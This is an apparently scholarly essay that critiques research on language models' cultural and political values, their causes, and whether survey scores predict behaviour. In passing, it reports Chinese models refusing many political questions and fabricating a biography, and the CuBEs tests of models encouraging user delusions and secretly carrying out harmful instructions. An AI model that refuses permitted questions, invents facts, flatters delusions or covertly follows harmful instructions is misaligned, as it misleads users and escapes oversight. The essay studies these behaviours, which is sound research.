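The Western lean of models' answers is better supported, since researchers found it in probabilities, chosen answers and written percentages. A simple preference for high numbers cannot explain it either. On the cultural map, a 10 for the importance of God counts as traditional, while a 10 for the justifiability of homosexuality counts towards self-expression. A model that simply favoured high numbers would seem both devout and permissive, unlike Swedes or Finns. To resemble them, it has to give a low number to the first question and a high number to the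 second, so the content of the questions must affect its answers. That supports the claim that the answers are close to Western ones, but the model may have learned only that such answers tend to appear together in text.

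## Explaining a model's values by where it was made

Researchers who find that language models' answers lean Western usually suggest a cause. In doing so, they risk repeating another error of national character studies, which is to treat something in a subject's past as the explanation for a trait because it could plausibly have produced it. Gorer linked Russian mood swings to swaddling. Researchers link a model's Western lean to English training text, or a Chinese lean to a Chinese developer.

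A recent example is Jeripity Venkata's study of personal advice, in which Japan was the only one of the ten countries where all three models gave more collectivist advice than the survey answers predicted. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of the Japanese in the training text, but did not examine any of that text. The tendency could equally have come from post-training. The gap may also reflect a flaw in the survey score, which rated Japanese respondents as fairly individualist partly because they were irreligious and accepted divorce.

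### Five possible causes

A company's location can affect a model's answers only indirectly, such as through the text the company uses or the laws it obeys. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines which country's rules chatbots apply when a question names no country. It leaves open whether its results come from translation, training text, post-training or companies' adjustments for local markets. Researchers studying cultural values need to distinguish at least five causes.

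| Possible cause | How it could work | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model learns the views that are most common in the text | Train copies of one model on different text |
| Prompt language | A question in Chinese makes answers typical of Chinese text more likely | Ask one model the same question in several languages |
| Post-training | The example answers and ratings favour certain views | Test one model before and after post-training |
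| Copying | A developer trains its model on answers that another company's model wrote | Train copies with and without those answers |
| Company policy and law | A company makes its model avoid or endorse certain positions | Compare topics that the law covers with topics that it doesn't |

The causes overlap, since a company can obey a law by filtering its training text, post-training the model, or both. Copying is the hardest to detect from outside. If a Chinese company trained its model partly on ChatGPT's answers, the model could lean toward American values even if everyone who worked on it was Chinese. None of the comparisons between countries described below rules this out.

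### Chinese models that resemble Americans

Luther and Brown gave the same questionnaire to four American models and two Chinese ones. In English and without a persona, the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 was the model closest to the United States, at a distance of 68.5. The American GPT-4 was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75). These distances depend on the constants that Luther and Brown chose, but the results don't support the idea that models' values resemble those of their developers' countries.

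Luther and Brown suggest that DeepSeek's "unique training method" limits how far prompts can move its models towards China. They did not test this, and a method unique to DeepSeek can't explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 also failed to come close to China, even when told to answer as a Chinese person.

Their other study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, includes a French model, Mistral Large. When told to answer as a French person, it gave answers that were closer to the United States (a distance of 132) than to France (212). The same was true of the six American and Chinese models in the test.

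In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose between options associated with 12 cultures, with no information about the user. They chose the British or American option about 35 per cent of the time, twice as often as an even choice would give. The lean was strongest in DeepSeek (Chinese) and Llama (American), and weakest in Qwen (Chinese) and Gemma (American). *DiSCo* attributes the shared pattern to unbalanced training data. The similarity suggests a shared cause, but that cause could also be copying or similar post-training. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found that the text open-weight models generate is heavily biased towards English. This fits the training-data explanation, although a model could learn mostly from English text without acquiring the values of English speakers.

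A model can also default to a country that is neither its developer's nor Western. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in each of 24 languages, and told the models to pick the place themselves. The models mostly picked a country where the language of the question was official. When the researchers set those answers aside, Japan came first for five models and tied with the United States for a sixth. Qwen mentioned Japan 1,861 times and China 434 times, while DeepSeek mentioned Japan 2,104 times and China 608 times.

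These numbers measure which countries come up in the models' answers, not whose values the models share. Someone who always mentions Japan when asked about traditional festivals does not necessarily think like a Japanese person. The result also depends on the task, since *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that 60 per cent of models' default answers were closest to the United States or Britain. But if the developer's country strongly influenced cultural defaults in general, Chinese models would probably mention China more often than this. The developer's country also cannot explain why three sizes of Qwen, all from the same company, landed so far apart on the cultural map in Nguyen and Ahmad's study.

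### Where the developer's country matters more

The developer's country is a better guide to a model's politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person. Asking a model to describe people is closer to ordinary use than asking for its opinions.

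Models from Western, Chinese, Russian and Arab developers favoured different kinds of people. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

That comparison changes the country and the language at the same time, so it can't show how much either contributed. The comparisons within each country avoid this problem, because the models all answered in the same language, and they show differences that the developer's country can't explain. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan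 differed in whether they favoured supporters of the United States and Europe or supporters of China and Russia.

Despite the title of their paper, Buyl and colleagues inferred the ideology of each model's creators from their company and country rather than measuring it. They write that they did not aim to identify causes.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ozerov asked them hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Most models were more favourable to China when he asked in Chinese, but the effect was much larger for Chinese models. Telling models that a company in the United States was using them generally made them less favourable to China. Some Chinese models also gave answers that criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes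 when asked whether China violates human rights, and gave a list. A Chinese developer therefore makes certain political answers more likely, but the same model can give different answers depending on the language and what it has been told about the user.

### A law as a cause

There is at least a documented reason to expect political answers to differ by where a model was made. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules that China introduced in August 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they offer certain models to the public.

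Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the other five models refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

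The researchers then tested other explanations, which studies of cultural values rarely do. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the difference between Chinese and other models should have been much smaller in English. Both groups refused less in English, but the drop was small compared with the difference between the groups. If Chinese models were less capable or more cautious, they should have refused about as often on 30 less sensitive topics as on the sensitive ones, but they refused much less. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the rules took effect, also had the lowest refusal rate of the four.

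The second test is less decisive because censorship also removes sensitive subjects from the Chinese text that companies use for training. But missing text would more likely cause ignorance than refusal, since a model usually has to recognise a subject to refuse to discuss it. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. They call their evidence observational and do not claim it proves that the rules caused the refusals. Still, their explanation has survived attempts to refute it, which Gorer could not say of his explanation based on swaddling.

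Refusals alone are becoming a poor measure of this influence. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Someone who counted only refusals might wrongly conclude that Chinese models had become freer.

### State media and foreign models

Chinese state media can affect an American company's models through the training text, even though Chinese law doesn't govern how the company trains them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text and found that 1.64 per cent of the documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the proportion was between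 3 and 24 per cent.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they took copies of Meta's Llama 2, which had learned from little Chinese text, and trained each further on one of three collections: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies ordinary post-training in English. When asked in Chinese, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects in the same direction.

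This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between companies, because the copies differed only in the added text. The second collection shows that the effect doesn't come only from Chinese news about the same events. But Llama 2 is small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in the latest models.

### Political positions and cultural values

This evidence does not show that Chinese models have Chinese cultural values. A company can satisfy the 2023 rules without changing what its model says about divorce, housework or trust in strangers. One DeepSeek model refused over a third of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, while other DeepSeek models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people on Hofstede's dimensions. Likewise, a model that scores high on individualism may still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

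The two subjects do overlap. Respect for authority is one of the ten questions behind the cultural map, and Ozerov counts general support for government authority as part of a "pro-China lean". Researchers could test whether political training has affected a model's broader values by asking it about authority without mentioning China or any government. For example, they could ask whether an employee should obey a manager she thinks is wrong. They would need to ask before and after the training, because the model might already have been deferential.

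### Before and after post-training

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. When a company releases both a base model and its post-trained version, researchers can compare them while keeping the original training text constant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs from American, French and Chinese companies. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down an aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked the models which country acted more justifiably. They also switched the countries' roles and asked which acted less justifiably, to separate a real preference from a habit of choosing the first answer.

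On their scale, 0 means no preference, and each point in favour of China multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.7. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after, or from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1. It also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to another called Bretherland. Six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from the developer's country, with Chinese models moving towards China and Western ones away from it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

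Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems. Mistral, the French model, gave almost no probability to either of the permitted answers before post-training, so its starting point is unreliable. Counting it among the six is also generous, because it favoured France only in French and disfavoured both France and China in English. The base version of another model, GLM, behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. Without these two, four of the remaining five moved as expected. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least four of five would do so about 19 per cent of the time.

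Even the result for Qwen depends on the format. When Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning before answering, it chose China about as often as the other country, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China. They also acknowledge that post-training might reveal a preference the base model already had rather than create one. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, but post-training uses data too, and the comparison can't show who, if anyone, intended the result.

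Bladon and Bent's results do not contradict Waight and colleagues' experiment with state media, which showed that text can change a model's political answers. Post-training can change them as well, perhaps by more.

### Post-training and broader defaults

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues made a similar comparison for the countries that models mention. They used a measure that is 1 if a model mentions all places equally often and 0 if it always mentions the same one. The measure fell after post-training in seven of eight models, and mentions of Japan and the United States became more dominant. For OLMo, a family of models with public versions from each stage of training, most of the change came in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example answers. In one OLMo model, the measure fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and then stayed about the same. But the researchers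 had to give base models a sentence to complete instead of a question, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked both kinds of model the same questions about facts that vary between countries, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. Across 32 models, half the answers to questions in languages other than English included the American fact, compared with the 26 per cent expected because some other countries share it. Post-training increased this lean towards American facts in every model family they compared.

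They also found a possible reason that has little to do with values. After post-training, models listed more answers to each question, and the models whose lists grew most tended to have the largest increase in American answers (a correlation of 0.95). When asked in Korean for the international dialling code, for instance, a model gave the Korean code and then added the American and Japanese ones. Developers may have taught their models to be thorough, and the United States may be the example that models most often add. If so, someone counting American answers would mistake a tendency to give longer lists for a preference for America.

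Values themselves may also change mainly at the first stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that later training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually had little effect on its values. In two widely used collections, the two answers in a pair differed mostly in style and length. This might explain why Durmus and colleagues saw no strong effect from further training on North Americans' ratings, since raters can't pass on their values by choosing between two answers that express the same ones.

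*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that post-training can set a cultural default. In it, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained copies of three models towards opposite ends of each of Hofstede's six dimensions. For example, they trained one copy to choose the more individualist of two actions in everyday situations, and another to choose the more collectivist one. The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The effect spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had excluded from the training.

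The copies also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which action expressed the requested value. They only occasionally recognised it and chose the other action anyway. Extra training in recognising the values restored much of the ability. A model may fail to answer as Egyptians would because its training text contained too little about Egypt, but Dierking and colleagues have shown that post-training could also be the cause, by weakening an ability the model once had.

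They don't claim to describe the models that companies release, which are trained on many kinds of examples with no single cultural direction. Their experiment shows that post-training can produce a cultural lean, but not that it produced the Western lean of any existing model.

### Exchanging the babies

Mead could only ask her readers to imagine exchanging Russian and American babies, and nobody could raise the same Russians both with and without swaddling. The comparison with national character studies fails most clearly here, because researchers can do something very close to this with language models. Waight and colleagues gave copies of one model different text, and Dierking and colleagues gave copies opposite post-training.

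An experiment that combined the two methods could separate the effect of the training text from the effect of post-training. Suppose researchers train one model on English text and another on Chinese text, then have Americans post-train one copy of each model and Chinese people post-train another. The table shows invented scores for how individualist the four models' answers are.

| | Post-training by Americans | Post-training by Chinese people |
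|---|---|---|
| English text | 70 | 50 |
| Chinese text | 66 | 46 |

Changing the post-training lowers the score by 20 points, and changing the text lowers it by 4. Comparing an American company's model with a Chinese company's is like comparing only the top left and bottom right cells of the table. That would show a 24-point difference, but not how much of it came from each change. Real companies differ in even more ways, and Chinese companies also train on a lot of English text.

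The effect of one cause might also depend on the other. If the bottom right score were 20 instead of 46, Chinese post-training would lower the score by 20 points after English text but by 46 after Chinese text. Asking which cause produced the whole difference would then make no sense. Researchers could test copying in the same way, by giving one copy of the model example answers from an American chatbot and another copy answers written by people. They should ask all the copies the same questions in the same languages, so that differences in the prompts don't affect the comparison.

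The main obstacle is that training many large models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, which is why Waight and colleagues added text to an existing small one. Companies also rarely disclose their training text or post-training details, and seldom release the base versions of their most capable models. Bladon and Bent used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger ones may behave differently.

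A newspaper that wants a model to summarise Chinese politics does not need to know what causes a model's lean. It can test several models on that task and choose the best. But a developer who wants to change the lean has to decide whether to alter the training text or the post-training, and altering one may not undo the effects of the other. Some developers have given Qwen further training to make it less favourable to China. Ozerov found that this reduced the lean in some versions, but that the original positions still sometimes appeared.

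## Do survey answers predict how a model treats its users?

Few people who use a chatbot will ever test its cultural values themselves. If they read that it scores high on individualism, they will reasonably expect it to give individualist advice. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour that was not used to compute them. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that consistent answers are not enough to establish this.

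The predictions of national character studies were hard to check. Gorer's wartime advice to spare the Japanese emperor depended on a prediction of what Japanese people would do if the Allies attacked him, and researchers could not repeat the war to test it. Researchers who study language models can repeat their tests, so they have much less excuse for not checking their predictions.

A survey could predict which of two models gives more individualist advice. It could also predict what a single model will favour. For example, a model that rates family above leisure might advise people to put their families first. A survey can succeed at one and fail at the other. If all models give much the same advice, a survey may predict that advice well but not which model's advice is more individualist.

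### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. The models also chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

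The researchers call the gaps alarming, partly because their main measure of agreement, which has a maximum of 1, was only 0.56 for the best model and 0.18 for the worst. But that measure depends on the values a model rejected, and rejections made up only 20 to 30 per cent of the answers. If a model accepted three quarters of the values in each task, and its answers in the two tasks were unrelated, they would still match in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of cases. They actually matched in 81 to 86 per cent, so for most of the models the stated values probably did predict the choice of action to some extent. GPT-3.5-turbo may be an exception, because in 1,385 of the 1,421 cases where its answers conflicted, it rejected a value and then chose the action that was supposed to express it.

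Some of the actions are also doubtful evidence of the values they are supposed to express. For example, delegating tasks and making sure that a team meets its deadlines is supposed to express social power. A model could choose this because it is good management and reject domination without inconsistency.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, built scenarios from questions in the World Values Survey. For a question about the importance of family, one scenario had a character whose spouse wanted to take in their elderly parents. Models rated how much they favoured agreeing and how much they favoured suggesting an assisted living facility instead. Their survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 according to Didenko and colleagues. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found a similarly weak correlation, below 0.3, between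 the values that simulated characters expressed in a questionnaire and how many coins they donated in a game.

A test seems to predict behaviour better when it resembles that behaviour. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 versions of open-weight models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. Among the 17 versions with enough usable answers, a typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

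Chetvergov and colleagues then ranked Schwartz's ten values by how strongly each kind of answer expressed them. The ranking from the ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from the choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking from the models' own writing. A general values questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.04 with the writing, which is the figure Didenko and colleagues cite. The correlations with writing may be lower partly because the programs that inferred values from the text found too little to label in many answers. No model met the researchers' own standard for treating its ratings, choices and writing as one profile.

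*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that many of the "behaviours" used in this kind of research are close to being questionnaires themselves, or have not been independently shown to express the value in question. A weak correlation between survey answers and behaviour could therefore be due to flaws in the survey, the behavioural test or both.

### Advice for people from 36 countries

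Asking a model for advice is closer to what users do than giving it a survey. For *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five of Hofstede's dimensions, partly with help from GPT-3.5. In one, a medicine would protect the user's vulnerable family from infection but leave the user in constant pain. Taking it counted as collectivist and refusing it as individualist. The researchers made five models pick a side, either telling them to imagine they were "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries or using a language closely tied to that country.

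The table shows how strongly the advice given in a national role correlated with the countries' published scores. "Achievement" is the newer name for the masculinity dimension.

| Model | Individualism | Achievement | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
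| Command R+ | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

The models adjusted their advice in roughly the right direction on individualism, but four of the five adjusted it in the wrong direction on power distance. Translating the dilemmas gave even less consistent results, with correlations for individualism ranging from −0.13 to 0.48.

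The paper is inconsistent about which of these results could be due to chance. According to the text, only one combination of model, method and dimension gave a significant correlation, but the paper's table of results marks most of them as significant, including one of 0.02. A correlation that small can be significant only with thousands of observations, so the table probably counts separate answers instead of countries. With 36 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 in either direction to be significant. Of the 25 correlations in the table above, six do so in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

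Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that models can tell opposing values apart but do not apply them consistently. They base the first claim on the finding that the advice sorted countries into high and low scorers with 58 to 86 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive if the two groups were uneven, because putting every country in the larger group would also give high accuracy.

It is also debatable whether a good adviser would pass this test. Whether someone should take a medicine that causes constant pain depends much more on how ill it makes them and how great the danger to the family is than on their nationality. The published scores may also be wrong. Models gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, which the researchers treat as a possible inaccuracy because the two countries have similar scores. But the reference-group effect can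 hide such a difference in questionnaires, so the models' advice could be right.

### What models make of a story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used a task less like a survey, in which people and models wrote the morals of stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and had each summary translated into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, 588 in total. Seven models did the same in the role of a native speaker from each country.

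The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer in meaning to a human reader's moral than the morals of two readers from the same country were to each other. But the models varied their morals much less between languages than people did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The models' morals tended to express widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and less often expressed power or hedonism.

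Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but most of the missing variety may not have been cultural. Readers who wrote in the same language disagreed almost as much as readers who wrote in different ones. On Wu and Piper's scale, the average similarity between two people's morals was 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 higher within a language. Some repetition was also to be expected from GPT-4o, because one model wrote all 14 of its morals, while the human morals being compared came from different people. Still, the models were told to answer as 14 different people, and they did this poorly.

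In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers preferred GPT-4o's to human-written ones, even when the human author came from their own country. They may have preferred GPT-4o's because the writing was more polished. When choosing between two human-written morals, they slightly preferred the one by an author from their own country.

In an earlier study, *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) had six models write children's stories and explain topics for people of 193 nationalities. The stories for Indian children featured boys called Raj, and those for British children featured boys called Oliver. Countries with similar survey scores did not get noticeably more similar texts. However, the researchers measured similarity by shared words, and two stories can both teach obedience while sharing few words.

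### Conversations set in particular countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models in simulated English-language conversations about work, health and family. They looked for six kinds of bad behaviour, including political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. One model played the user and scored the behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). They ran the test with no country specified and again with scenarios set in each of 12 countries.

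Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when the scenarios named no country, but averaged 2.7 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2's score for secretly carrying out a harmful instruction rose from 4.7 with no country named to an average of 8.3 across the 12. The researchers counted 15 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour in which the test without a country over- or understated the problem.

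These scores are based on nine conversations per country for each model and behaviour, and the scenarios varied by country. Political scenarios with no country specified tended to be about American conservatives and progressives, while others were about religion or colonialism. Claude may therefore have been responding to the subject rather than to who was asking. Even so, if one set of conversations poorly predicts another set about the same behaviour, ten survey questions are unlikely to predict both well. Ayad and colleagues did not give the models a values survey, so they could not test this directly.

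### The missing study

No published study seems to have correlated many models' cultural survey scores with how those models treat users. Kharchenko and colleagues compared models' advice with surveys of people, as did Jeripity Venkata. Wu and Piper compared models with human readers, and Khan and colleagues used cover letters to test whether ratings stayed stable.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, used more natural questions than most surveys do. Two American and two Chinese models judged 281 statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The researchers report that each pair resembled the people of its own country on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. But for this comparison they kept only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, which makes any difference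 look larger. On all the statements about power distance, the American models averaged −0.31 and the Chinese models −0.24, on a scale from −2 to 2. That gap of 0.07 is smaller than the gap of 0.42 between the two American models. The models' judgments of these statements are also still survey answers.

The closest thing to the missing study concerns prejudice and morality instead of culture. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The tests correlated with one another as psychologists would expect, but the scores did not predict the models' behaviour. Models that scored as less sexist or racist sometimes behaved worse.

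One plausible explanation is that post-training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements without changing the adjectives they use to describe women in a letter. Cultural surveys could fail in the same way, but they could also predict behavior better, since developers have less reason to train a model to give a particular answer about leisure time. Seventeen models are also too few to detect a modest relationship. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and a researcher would need about 85 models for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues tested 106, so a study that large is feasible, though related models from one company would provide less evidence than independent ones.

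### Do default answers matter in themselves?

Jung and colleagues argue that a test is of fundamentally limited use if its results do not match what a model does in practice. On this view, survey answers matter only as predictors of that behavior. Telling a researcher that leisure is "rather important" harms nobody, but a model may harm a user by advising her to defy her family in a place where that is dangerous.

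The opposing view is that a model's answers are already part of how it treats people. If a user asks whether divorce is justifiable, the reply is itself the behaviour to be predicted. Negru and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and worry that one set of supposedly universal beliefs could distort the values of users who do not share them. They cite work by Maurice Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated model affected people's own views. Even a slight lean could matter when a model answers the same question for millions of people.

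This is a good reason to study default answers, but a weaker defence of the surveys researchers have used. Users usually get several paragraphs, which may set out both sides or decline to take a side. Millions of people read those paragraphs, while almost nobody but the researcher reads a survey score. A researcher who claims that the score matters therefore still has to show that it predicts what the paragraphs will contain (predictive validity).

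*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) avoids much of this problem by examining ordinary responses. It compares the default responses of 21 models with the kinds of response people preferred in nationally representative surveys in five countries. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the paper warns against assuming that social science surveys apply directly to conversations with a chatbot. For example, a Jordanian who holds traditional views about divorce may still want a chatbot to set out her legal options without moralizing, and her answers to a values survey would not reveal that, even if a model could reproduce them perfectly.

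## What a sound claim about a model's cultural values needs

If a survey score does not predict how a chatbot treats people, whoever reports the score has to explain what it does measure. Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests in the 1950s. They could check a test meant to predict who would pass a course by seeing who passed, but they could not check an anxiety test by looking up a person's true level of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to judge tests like the anxiety test in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The idea came from a committee considering how to evaluate projective techniques, which include the inkblots that Wallace showed to the Tuscarora.

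Cronbach and Meehl argued that a concept such as anxiety gets its meaning from its links to other things, some of which people can observe. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears he has failed an exam. This correlation alone does not show that the test measures anxiety, because it might measure ambition. The case for anxiety is stronger if the scores also match his friends' ratings of how tense he is, are highest among anxious patients, and are unrelated to career plans. If such predictions keep failing, something is wrong with the test or the theory behind it, and a researcher who revises either must try the new version on fresh data. They wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation," and Gorer's explanation of Russian moods is a good example of rationalization.

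They also insisted that researchers validate the inferences drawn from a test rather than the test itself. The ten questions behind the cultural map may be good for comparing countries but poor for predicting a chatbot's advice.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this tradition to AI. They separate the loose idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the numbers. They argue that AI researchers often jump from the loose idea to the instrument, so nobody can tell what the numbers measure. A definition of "Nordic values" might be "average answers to these ten questions that are closer to Nordic averages than to those of any other region". One reason they give for writing a definition down is that people without technical knowledge, such as a Dane who can't program, could then object to it.

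*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 16 per cent of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to measure how well a model detects that a request depends on culture, identifies the relevant culture, and answers appropriately. A model could have this skill without holding any culture's values.

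### Describing the answers

An author should state whether her claim is about closeness, imitation, possession, origin or treatment. One sentence in the abstract is enough, though the title may have to be less striking as a result.

She should also give the exact version of the model, the date, the full prompt, the language and the temperature, and state whether each question came in a new conversation, because earlier questions can affect later answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a study in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as questions accumulated. These details can go in an appendix. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) names its four models and lists 101 questions, 13 combinations of language and country, and 16 combinations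 of model and prompt. The product of these three numbers is 21,008, which is the number of responses it reports. A reader can therefore see what the study covers, and that if each response is a single answer, the study may not measure how much answers vary by chance.

To report the spread in a model's answers, a researcher has to repeat the questions, vary the wording, reverse the options, and publish a range with every position, as Nguyen and Ahmad recommend. Reversing the options doubles the number of queries, but she can use fewer repeats. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. She should also publish the refusal rate for each question, because refusals are too common to leave out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites rates near 30 per cent on standard human questionnaires.

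Averages can hide disagreement within a model's answers. In an earlier study by Didenko and colleagues, two Russian models chose the individualist option in some scenarios and the collectivist option in others, and an average would have made them look moderate. A researcher meets this criterion by publishing how often the model gave each answer, next to the same figures for people, and how far the model's answers are from those of several countries, not only the nearest. She already has the model's answers, and the World Values Survey publishes the human ones. The spread of a model's answers will probably often differ from the spread of people's answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that training models to behave acceptably narrows the range of values they express.

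Researchers can add a safeguard with perhaps an hour of programming by putting two dummy respondents through the whole analysis, one answering at random and one always choosing the midpoint. If either lands about as close to a country as the model does, the model's closeness is not evidence of anything cultural. Random answers are a realistic comparison, at least for models without post-training. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that such models spread their answers in much the same way whichever question from an American survey they were given.

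A model's distance from a country's average also needs to be compared with the distances of the country's own people. The researcher can place individual Danes on the map and count how many are further from the Danish average than the model is. Without this figure, she might call a model un-Danish when half of all Danes are at least as far from the average. The comparison takes little work if the survey has published individual answers, but it is impossible if only country scores are available, as with much of Hofstede's data.

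### Interpreting them

Before calling a score "individualism", a researcher should show that the questions group together in models' answers as they do in the human data. This requires dozens of models, so it is one of the more demanding criteria. If they don't group together, she can still report the answers to each question. She could also compare priorities instead of scores. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) examines how people and models rank the same statements against one another, which shows how they trade one value off against another. The human results barely changed when the researchers left out any one participant. However, there were only 35 participants, according to Didenko and colleagues, and a different group might have produced another pattern.

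Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that stability can count against an interpretation as well as for it. If a model gives the same answers in Danish and Arabic, that is evidence for the claim that it has fixed values and against the claim that it adapts to its users' culture.

A claim about treatment needs a tested prediction about ordinary use. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a university's summary of a conference paper, describes a good example. The researchers scored models on how well they captured similarities between countries in matters such as food and religion, then had six models recommend recipes to simulated users in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had scored well, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. Human volunteers still found the recipes repetitive, so a measure can predict which model is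 better even when none is very good. This kind of check takes weeks and needs human judges.

Researchers who claim to know where a model's values come from need to compare copies of the model that differ only in the supposed cause, such as the training text. Few can afford to do this for large models, but the others can leave out the claim.

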